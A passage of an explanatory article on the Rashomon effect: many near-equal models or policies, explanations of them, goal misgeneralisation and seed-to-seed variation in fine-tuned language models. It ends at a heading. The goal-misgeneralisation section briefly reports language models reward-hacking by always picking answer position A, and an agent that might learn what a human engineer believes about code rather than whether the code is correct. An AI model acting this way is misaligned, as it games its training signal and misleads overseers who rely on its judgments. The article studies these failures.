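# What an explanation explains when many near-equal policies exist

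## Background: policies, sets of good models and surrogate explanations

Training a machine-learning system on a single task can produce many different models that score almost equally well. Suppose a delivery company trains a vehicle's controller twice, changing only the random starting weights of the neural network. Both controllers complete the same share of deliveries. An analyst applies the same explanation method to each and finds that the most important input is fuel level for the first controller and position for the second. The company deploys the first controller. Its explanation might describe that one controller, something any good controller for the job would share, or an accident of one training run, and we can't tell which from the score.

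*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a similar contrast between fuel and position to extend the Rashomon effect, an old problem in statistics, to systems that act step by step. People often explain a controller by building a simple, readable copy of it, which raises a related problem. The copy may agree with the original almost everywhere and still differ from it in rare situations.

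### Policies, return and occupancy

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. In a task with no natural end, that total could be infinite, so researchers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

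Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in a state, or in a state and action together. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

A vehicle that meets only two states, clear road and fog, illustrates how these quantities relate. In every period the road is clear with probability 0.99 and foggy with probability 0.01, however the vehicle drives. Driving fast on a clear road or slowly in fog earns a reward of 1, and driving fast in fog earns 0. Policy A drives fast on a clear road and slowly in fog, while policy B always drives fast. With γ = 0.9, policy A earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Policy B earns nothing in fog, so its discounted total averages 9.9.

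The occupancy of fog is 0.01 under both policies. Weighting each reward by the occupancy of its state and action, then summing, gives 1 for A and 0.99 for B, in each case the return times 1 − γ. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines the value of a policy as this weighted sum. The two scores are close because the policies differ only in fog, where they spend one per cent of their time. In most tasks, unlike this one, the action also affects which state comes next, so the policy partly determines which states occur. One bad action in a rare state, such as passing the last petrol station with an empty tank, can then lose all the reward that would have followed.

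A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it later receives. If the company moves the vehicle to a coast where it is foggy a fifth of the time, policy A still collects 10, but policy B drops to 8.

Language models fit the same scheme. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action as the next token, which the transition appends to the text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds the usual reward convention of no discounting (γ = 1) and a single reward when the text is complete. The occupancy formula above does not work for γ = 1 because its first factor is then zero, but one can use the unweighted share of steps spent in a state instead. Nearly every individual state of a language model is rare because the same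 long text hardly ever occurs twice. Rare states therefore have to be discussed in groups, such as requests in a certain language or conversations that contain a certain phrase.

### The Rashomon effect and the Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. In Breiman's simplest illustration, an analyst wants to choose the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations, and a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and the second uses 5,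 6, 15, 21 and 22, so they have none in common. The third shares only variable 8 with the first, and gives it a weight of −13.2 where the first has −0.6.

Breiman saw the same thing in more flexible models. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman mentions these results only in passing and gives few details, so they serve better as examples than as measurements. He used them to criticize the habit of fitting one model and treating it as a description of nature's mechanism. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that analysts who work this way could not determine which model had generated their data.

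Later authors turned the effect into a set with an exact definition. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss of model f (its average error by some measure), and L* the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Each part of this definition has to be chosen. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures the tolerance from a chosen reference model, which might be a rule already in use at a hospital. It also distinguishes the set based on expected loss in the whole population from the set based on loss in the data at hand, and a model can belong to only one of them. The choice of tolerance also affects which models are included. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) reports that, on a credit-scoring data set, logistic regression reaches an AUC of 0.801,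 neural networks 0.792 and random forests 0.757. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Parikh calls these performances comparable, but a tolerance of 0.01 would exclude the random forests.

For policies, Shihab and colleagues define the set by value instead of loss, so it contains every policy in the class F whose value is within ε of the optimum. In the fog example, a tolerance of 0.01 includes both policies, while 0.005 includes only A. The class may contain every possible policy or only those that a particular training pipeline produces, so an auditor who knows the pipeline has a smaller set to consider. Gross and colleagues use the term more strictly, for policies that behave identically and differ only internally.

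*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) also widens the definition, grouping two models together if they are close on every measure a developer cares about, which may include fairness or robustness as well as loss. This is nearer to how developers choose models in practice, but closeness between pairs is not transitive. With a threshold of one percentage point, an accuracy of 80% matches 81%, and 81% matches 82%, but 80% does not match 82%. Measuring every model against one fixed benchmark avoids this problem.

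### Predictive multiplicity

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with near-equal overall performance give different answers on individual cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced the two standard measures in 2020. Both compare models with a reference model, normally the one a developer intends to use. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it.

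The table shows three models that predict whether ten borrowers will repay (1) or default (0). Each of them gets eight cases right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
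| Model 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Model 2 disagrees with the reference on borrowers 9 and 10, which is 20% of the cases. Model 3 disagrees with it on borrowers 3, 5, 6 and 10, or 40%. Discrepancy is the larger of these two figures, 40%. Ambiguity is the share of borrowers on whom at least one of the two models disagrees with the reference. Those are borrowers 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10, so ambiguity is 50%.

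Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two yes-or-no models disagree on a case, one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than their combined number of errors. Two models with 20% errors each can differ on at most 40% of cases, and model 3 reaches that limit. Accuracy does not limit ambiguity in this way. If we replace models 2 and 3 with four models that err on borrowers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9 respectively, then for every borrower, at least one good model contradicts the reference. Ambiguity is therefore 100%, while discrepancy stays at 40%.

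A developer can use discrepancy to see how many decisions could change if one competing model replaced the reference model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends discrepancy and ambiguity from yes-or-no answers to risk estimates, notes that ambiguity can be used to find the share of cases a system would decline if it made no prediction wherever some competing model disagreed with the reference model.

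Neither measure captures differences between models that produce the same outputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish between how many good models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far the input features behind a shared prediction differ. They trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than varying the other two sources, but their predictions disagreed more. The networks were small by current standards, but the result shows that the number of good models is not enough to infer how much their predictions disagree.

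### Why sets of good models exist

Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones, and the practical difference lies in what would remove them.

Statistical causes of multiplicity come from limited and noisy data. A model's error on a sample differs from its error in the population, and a standard bound on this gap is of order √(d/n), where d measures the flexibility of the model class and n is the number of cases. The data cannot distinguish models whose true errors differ by less than that. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the bound, so this source of multiplicity shrinks as data accumulate. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found a matching trend in explanations when they compared the feature importances of several well-performing models on five public data sets. The importances varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and gradually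 converged as the sample grew. Their models did not include neural networks, for which other causes matter more.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove structural causes. The loss of a neural network has many separate low points, and some of them differ only trivially. For example, reordering the k units of a layer, along with their connections, gives k! sets of weights that compute the same function. Other differences have consequences. If the delivery vehicle's training records contain no fog, a million more records without fog will leave policies A and B tied. Similarly, when an unmeasured variable influences both a treatment and its outcome, several accounts of the treatment's effect fit the observations perfectly, and choosing between them requires an experiment, a new measurement or an extra assumption.

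Procedural causes are choices developers make when building the model, such as stopping training early, picking a random seed, or using only short decision trees so that others can read the result. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers make some of these choices on purpose, some by convention and some arbitrarily, with the seed as the clearest arbitrary choice. Before training, developers know roughly which way a fairness constraint will change the model, but they don't know this about a seed.

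The three kinds of cause overlap. A seed changes the outcome of training largely because the loss has many low points where training can end, so the same pair of differing networks is evidence of both a structural and a procedural cause. Parikh concedes that separating the two cleanly would require knowing what perfect optimisation would have produced. The distinction still helps with the delivery company's problem. More data should bring the two controllers' explanations closer together if the controllers differ because data were scarce, but more data of the same kind will not do so if the records never covered the situations that would tell the controllers apart.

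### Attributions, circuits and surrogates

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Some methods measure how strongly a small change in each input would move the output. SHAP, which Poiret and colleagues used, divides the credit for a prediction among the features based on what each adds to every combination of the others. Fisher and colleagues score a feature's importance to a model as a whole. They scramble the feature and divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before, so a score of 2 means the loss doubled and a score of 1 means the model did not depend on the feature. Apicella and colleagues caution that attributions link a prediction to input features but do not establish which internal computation produced it.

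Researchers who study circuits try to supply that missing part. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that they think is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as the few units that carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. They typically test this by switching components off or altering their activity, then checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, built to imitate a system in a form people can read. It is usually made by recording the system's outputs on many inputs and training the simpler model to reproduce them. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the system's on a stated distribution of inputs. A surrogate of a policy is itself a policy, so it has its own return and may or may not belong to the Rashomon set. For policy A in the fog example, the shortest readable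 surrogate is the rule "always drive fast", which is policy B and agrees with A 99% of the time.

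## Three degrees of equality between policies

Two policies can be equal to three degrees. They have near-equal return when their returns differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The rule "always drive fast" and the careful policy it imitates are equal only in this weak sense. Two policies are equal on reached states when, in a given environment, they take the same action in every state they enter. They are equal everywhere when they take the same action in every possible state, including states that this environment never produces.

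The delivery vehicle example shows how the three degrees differ. Where fog comes in one period out of a hundred, policies A and B have near-equal return, but both encounter fog and act differently in it. In a town that never has fog, they are equal on reached states because both drive fast on clear roads, so observing them there could not distinguish them. They are still not equal everywhere, because they would act differently in fog if the company moved them to the coast. Even policies that are equal everywhere can work differently inside. For example, one might look up its action in a table while the other calculates it.

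### Near-equal return with different actions

Policies with near-equal return can disagree in far more than one per cent of states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared successive versions of neural networks learning to play Atari games. A single training update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates such a change would take, and their median estimate was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. These states came from the agents' own recorded play, so they were not unusual.

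Most of the swaps were not between actions with the same effect. But the researchers saw fewer swaps when they used a learning method that widens the gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others, so many swaps probably happened where the choice mattered little.

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, ranked states by how much a trained policy's decision there affected success, then replaced its decisions in the low-ranked states with a default, "repeat the previous action". In Pong, the policy kept 90% of its reward while making its own decisions in only 21% of states. In Riverraid, it had to make its own decisions in 95% of states to do so, and in several games the altered policy never reached 90% of the original reward. The default sometimes matches what the policy would have done, so these figures overstate how often the altered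 and original policies act differently. Many developers would also not call a 10% loss near-equal. Still, in some tasks most individual decisions have little influence on the score.

### The performance-difference identity

An exact formula shows which disagreements a score can hide:

J(π′) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ d^π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A^π(s, a)

Here π is the original policy and π′ the one that replaces it. J is a policy's average return and γ is the discount factor. The occupancy of state s under the new policy is d^π′(s), and π′(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in that state. The last term, A^π(s, a), is the advantage of action a. It is the expected return from taking a once in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected return from following π from s onwards. When the advantage is negative, its size is the expected return lost by taking a once and otherwise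 following π.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the identity to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) gives it in the form above. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out the proof, which follows one run of the new policy. Let V(s) be the return that π would earn from state s onwards. The average advantage at step t equals the reward at that step, plus γV of the next state, minus V of the present state. If we multiply the equation for each step by γᵗ and add them up, every V except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the return of the new policy minus the return of the old one.

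In the fog example, let π be policy A and π′ policy B, with γ = 0.9. Driving fast in fog loses a reward of 1 and changes nothing afterwards, so its advantage is −1. Fog has an occupancy of 0.01, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. The difference in return is 10 × 0.01 × (−1) = −0.1, which matches the returns of 9.9 and 10.

Now suppose that driving fast in fog wrecks the vehicle, which then earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Policy A would have earned 10 from that point, so the advantage of driving fast falls to −10. The occupancy of fog under policy B also falls, to about 0.0092, because a wrecked vehicle meets no more fog. The difference in return becomes 10 × 0.0092 × (−10), or about −0.92. The formula uses the occupancy under the new policy, B, so an engineer who used 0.01 from policy A's records would get −1. The error can be much larger when the new policy leads to states that the old one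 avoided.

The consequence for sets of good policies is easiest to see in the scaled value that Shihab and colleagues use, which is the return times 1 − γ. Suppose π is optimal and π′ differs from it in a single state, at a cost c each time. Then π′ belongs to the Rashomon set with tolerance ε whenever

d^π′(s) × c ≤ ε

Below that threshold, near-equal return does not constrain what the policy does in state s. If fog comes once in a thousand periods, its occupancy under policy B is about 0.00099. Multiplying this by a loss of 10 gives 0.0099, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. A policy that wrecks the vehicle every time it meets fog would then count as near-optimal.

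When policies differ in several states, the products add up. The same tolerance can allow one disastrous action in a rare state or many nearly harmless ones in common states, as in the Atari games. If π is not optimal, some actions have positive advantages, and gains in common states can offset losses in rare ones. A new version of a policy can then outscore the old one and still do worse in an emergency. A surrogate that errs in a rare state can also keep a good score. Shihab and colleagues study how many queries an auditor might need to find such a state.

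For language models, whose return usually has no discount, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a version of the identity that sums over the steps of a finite episode, so the same reasoning applies. Both versions describe what near-equal return permits, but how often training produces a policy with a serious error in a rare state is an empirical question.

### Identical behaviour in a taxi task

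Equality on reached states is hard to establish by observation, because chance can make even two runs of the same policy differ. Gross and colleagues avoided this problem by computing behaviour exactly. Their simulated taxi collects passengers at one of four places, takes them to their destinations and must not run out of fuel. It can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. Its ten inputs include its coordinates, its fuel, the locations of the passenger and the destination, the number of jobs done and a flag named "done".

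The researchers used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in a formal model, to find an optimal policy for completing five jobs. They recorded this expert's action in every state of the model and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each from a different random seed. For each network, they built the induced Markov chain, which lists the states the taxi can reach under that policy and the probabilities of moving between them. They started from the initial state, looked up the network's action, added every state that could follow, and repeated this for each new state until no more appeared. Two policies with the same chain are equal on reached states, and this comparison has no sampling error.

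The 100 policies fell into 10 classes, with identical behaviour within each class. The largest class contained 82 policies, all of which always complete five jobs. The other 18 policies either never complete five jobs or do so only some of the time.

Gross and colleagues then ranked each network's inputs by a gradient-based feature attribution, which tests the effect of small changes in each input. The rankings differed among the 82 policies, with fuel second in some and one of the taxi's coordinates second in others.

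The 21 printed rankings differ only modestly. "Done" is always first, fuel and the two coordinates take places two to four, and the passenger input is always fifth. Many inputs shift by only one or two places, and none by more than three. Each printed ranking is shared by at least two policies, so the remaining 61 rankings may vary more.

The differences also may not be purely internal. The researchers combined the importance scores over every state in the model, but the Markov chains cover only the states the taxi reaches. Two policies might therefore have different rankings because they act differently in states the taxi never reaches. The "done" flag ranks first, but if it marks the end of the episode, as its name suggests, it stays off for as long as the taxi has anything to decide. Its score then measures how the network would respond to a change that never occurs while the taxi is driving.

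Even so, the exact comparison improves on studies of near-equal models. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models to classify a car's actions in real traffic scenes. The models performed within 2% of each other but differed considerably in which features mattered. Some of that difference might come from predictive multiplicity, where models with similar performance make different predictions for the same input. The 82 policies in the taxi study at least take the same action at every step of the five-job task.

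### What happened when the taxi had more jobs

Gross and colleagues next took five policies with identical behaviour and raised the number of jobs from five to as many as ten. After the fifth job, the taxi has to keep working in states where the original task would have ended. The table gives the probability of completing all jobs.

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
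| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy, best case | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At seven jobs, one policy always succeeds and two always fail, although no test on the original task could have told them apart. This is direct evidence that policies can be equal on the states they reach in the original task and still differ on other states.

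The majority vote takes whichever action most of the five policies choose. At seven jobs it always succeeds, while a policy picked at random would succeed 42% of the time. At eight jobs it always fails, which is worse than the five policies' average. It never does better than policy 2. Voting is a reasonable precaution for someone who cannot tell which policy is best, but the evidence here comes from one set of five policies under one kind of change.

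The permissive policy allows, in each state, any action that at least one of the five would take. It leaves the choice among those actions open, so a taxi could not simply follow it. The model checker found that some way of choosing completes all ten jobs with certainty, but identifying it requires a model of the new task and a search. The search is smaller than one over the full task, with 6,209 states instead of 72,064. The permissive policy also allows bad choices, such as always following policy 1, so the worst case at seven jobs is certain failure.

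Gross and colleagues suggest that behaviour under such changes gives an objective way to judge explanations of policies that are otherwise indistinguishable. This is not yet supported by their results, which do not show that the importance rankings predict which policies will fail. They leave the relation between attributions and particular kinds of shift to future work. A direct test would check, across all 82 policies, whether those most sensitive to the number of jobs done fail first when that number rises.

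### Goal misgeneralisation

The taxi results give only success rates, so the failing policies may simply have acted erratically. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

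On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions. States with the coin elsewhere have an occupancy of zero, so weighting a mistake there by occupancy gives zero, however bad the mistake is, and even the strictest tolerance would not exclude the wrong policy.

A raw success rate can hide this failure even after the coin has moved. In a later retest, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

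Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, leaving the place that the critic rated highest. An analyst who explained the agent by its critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. The actor and critic came from the same training run but had learned different substitutes for the coin.

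The same ambiguity arises in other tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether a human engineer would believe it is. These predictions differ on code designed to fool the engineer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A, and language models learned to pick that position instead of the correct answer.

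The obvious remedy is to include training cases that separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins at varying positions in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a condition under which such cases are too few to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of training levels. A policy that fails completely on those levels and is perfect on the rest loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than the tolerance, some near-optimal policy pursues the wrong goal wherever the goals conflict. This is the earlier condition on occupancy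 and lost return, applied to whole levels instead of single states.

In these experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for keys and chests. Under ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. The 2% that helped in CoinRun is therefore not reliably enough for other tasks.

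Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training on the levels where a policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, so that these levels appear more often than they naturally would. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. Practical versions did better than ordinary training in most cases but still failed when the informative levels were very rare. In the keys-and-chests task, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the shortfall badly. The method also assumes that developers can generate the informative levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

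Behaviour that training leaves open can still follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The reward had not determined which object in a pair an agent should prefer, but most agents' preferences were consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted its more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training often persisted through a second.

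Brown and Young could also predict preferences fairly well from an agent's training history, so a training pipeline probably produces a narrower range of policies than the score alone would allow. The direction of the preference still depends on the setting. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

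Reading a policy can reveal faults that do not show in its score. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree policy that learned to cross a small grid with lava. It solved the training task consistently, but it had learned a goal that did not carry over when the target and the lava moved. This fault was visible in the tree. Neural networks trained on the task behaved the same way, but in them the fault could easily have gone unnoticed. Because the tree was the policy itself, reading it was informative about every state. A tree fitted afterwards to a neural network's behaviour on the training levels would not offer the same assurance.

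### Equality everywhere and differences inside

Suppose a controller refuels whenever the distance left to drive, g, exceeds the distance its fuel will cover, f. One network has a hidden unit for each quantity and outputs g − f. Another has hidden units for g + f and g − f, and copies g − f to its output. The two networks give the same output for every input, but an analyst looking for a unit that tracks fuel will find one only in the first.

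Gradient-based importance scores would be identical for these two networks, since the gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input. Equal actions are a weaker condition than equal outputs, though. A third controller could output (g − f)eᶠ, which is positive exactly when g − f is positive, so it refuels in the same states. At f = 1 and g = 2, the gradient of this output with respect to fuel is zero, while in the first network the gradients for fuel and distance are equal in size. Policies can therefore choose the same action in every state and still receive different feature attributions.

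Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom remains in networks with two linear layers. Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden values, then by W₂ to get its output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

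The hidden values change from W₁x to QW₁x and can take almost any form. In one constructed solution, the hidden values of a set of items traced the outline of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice, while requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. In networks that are robust to weight noise, the task determines the pattern of similarities between hidden representations. The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear ones gave similar results. Evidence that two networks tolerate small changes to their weights would therefore be some reason to expect similar representations.

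*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so one picture shows everything a network does. One network came from an open-ended process of evolution, and the researchers trained another by standard methods to draw the same picture of a skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network had orderly parts that corresponded to features of the image, while the trained network split those features up and tangled them together. Changing weights in the evolved network tended to vary the skull in meaningful ways, whereas changing them in the trained network tended to spoil it. Equality everywhere holds only for the networks' current weights, so their outputs could differ after further training. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar disorder, but their evidence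 comes from small networks that each draw one image.

Whether two networks count as internally different also depends on the level of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for modular addition, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, as on a twelve-hour clock. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm combines two positions by multiplication, while the "pizza" algorithm averages them and works with the resulting point inside the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analysed networks of both types and found that they carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. An explanation at that level would fit both networks, while an account of the individual operations would fit only one.

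## Near-equal fine-tuned language models

Gross and colleagues could list every state their taxi reached. Nobody can do that for a language model, whose states are texts, so developers compare language models by their scores on samples. They usually pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Two fine-tuned models count as near-equal here if they start from the same base model and end with about the same benchmark score or training loss, despite different random seeds, data orders or adapters.

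An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the base model's weights stay fixed. LoRA, a common method, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The seed sets A's random starting values and the order of the training examples, but it does not fix the final model. In *AQLoRA* (2026), results varied about as much across three runs with the same seed as across six runs with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 percentage points), because the training software did not force the processors to repeat their calculations exactly.

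LoRA adapters trained from different seeds can have weights that look unrelated and still do nearly the same thing. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 seeds of a model that predicts brain scans. The weight updates from two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. A LoRA update depends heavily on the randomly initialized matrix A, which changes little in training, so updates from different seeds are nearly perpendicular whatever the adapters compute. Finding out whether two fine-tuned models differ therefore requires comparing their activations or outputs.

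### What a single score leaves open

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100 wrong answers, and they all give the same score. The score also doesn't directly measure what the model does with texts outside the benchmark, although the model assigns a probability to every possible next token after each of those texts. Training loss uses more information, since it depends on the probability the model gave to each token of the training answers, but it is also a single average over one set of examples.

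In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) compared 100 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test of whether one sentence implies another. On cases where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

### Stable scores and changing answers

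Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how much scores varied between seeds and how often predictions agreed on single items. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks, then compared the predictions of all ten pairs of seeds. The table shows six of the yes-or-no tasks. Its last column gives the most that two models could disagree, given their accuracy, which is twice the average error rate.

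| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Average disagreement between two seeds | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.7% | 0.71 | 1.9% | 8.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% | 29.9% |
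| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 84.0% | 0.47 | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% | 63.2% |

A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same across fine-tuning seeds while its individual answers change. Accuracy varied a tenth as much on QQP as on SST-2, but the answers from two seeds differed on twice as many QQP items. On BoolQ, accuracy hardly varied from seed to seed, but about one answer in 19 changed.

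The models still disagree far less than their accuracy would allow. On BoolQ, two seeds were both right on 82.4% of questions and both wrong on 12.3%. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 25% of questions instead of 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues open their paper with a drawing of two hypothetical models that each have 60% accuracy but agree on only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. In their measurements, average agreement never fell below 67%, even on tasks where accuracy was unstable.

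On some of those unstable tasks, the fine-tuned models were not nearly equal in accuracy. In a second version of RTE, with twice the learning rate, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 18 points, which suggests that training failed for some seeds.

Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry in which adapters for a seven-billion-parameter model disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions when only the seed changed. Across the seeds, the prediction changed at least once for 6.2% of items. The adapters also shared many errors, and all nine retrained versions missed the same 18 items. The team had first concluded that the amount of training data affected the score, but this effect disappeared when they retrained with new seeds.

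Small differences in score can also arise by chance from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. With the smaller version, the seeds in the top 15% on one set of questions were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of questions were unlimited. With the larger version, whose fine-tuning was less stable, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation reflected real differences between the models. A developer who keeps the best of several seeds may therefore be choosing a better model or one that happened to do well on those test questions.

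### Predicting disagreement from one model

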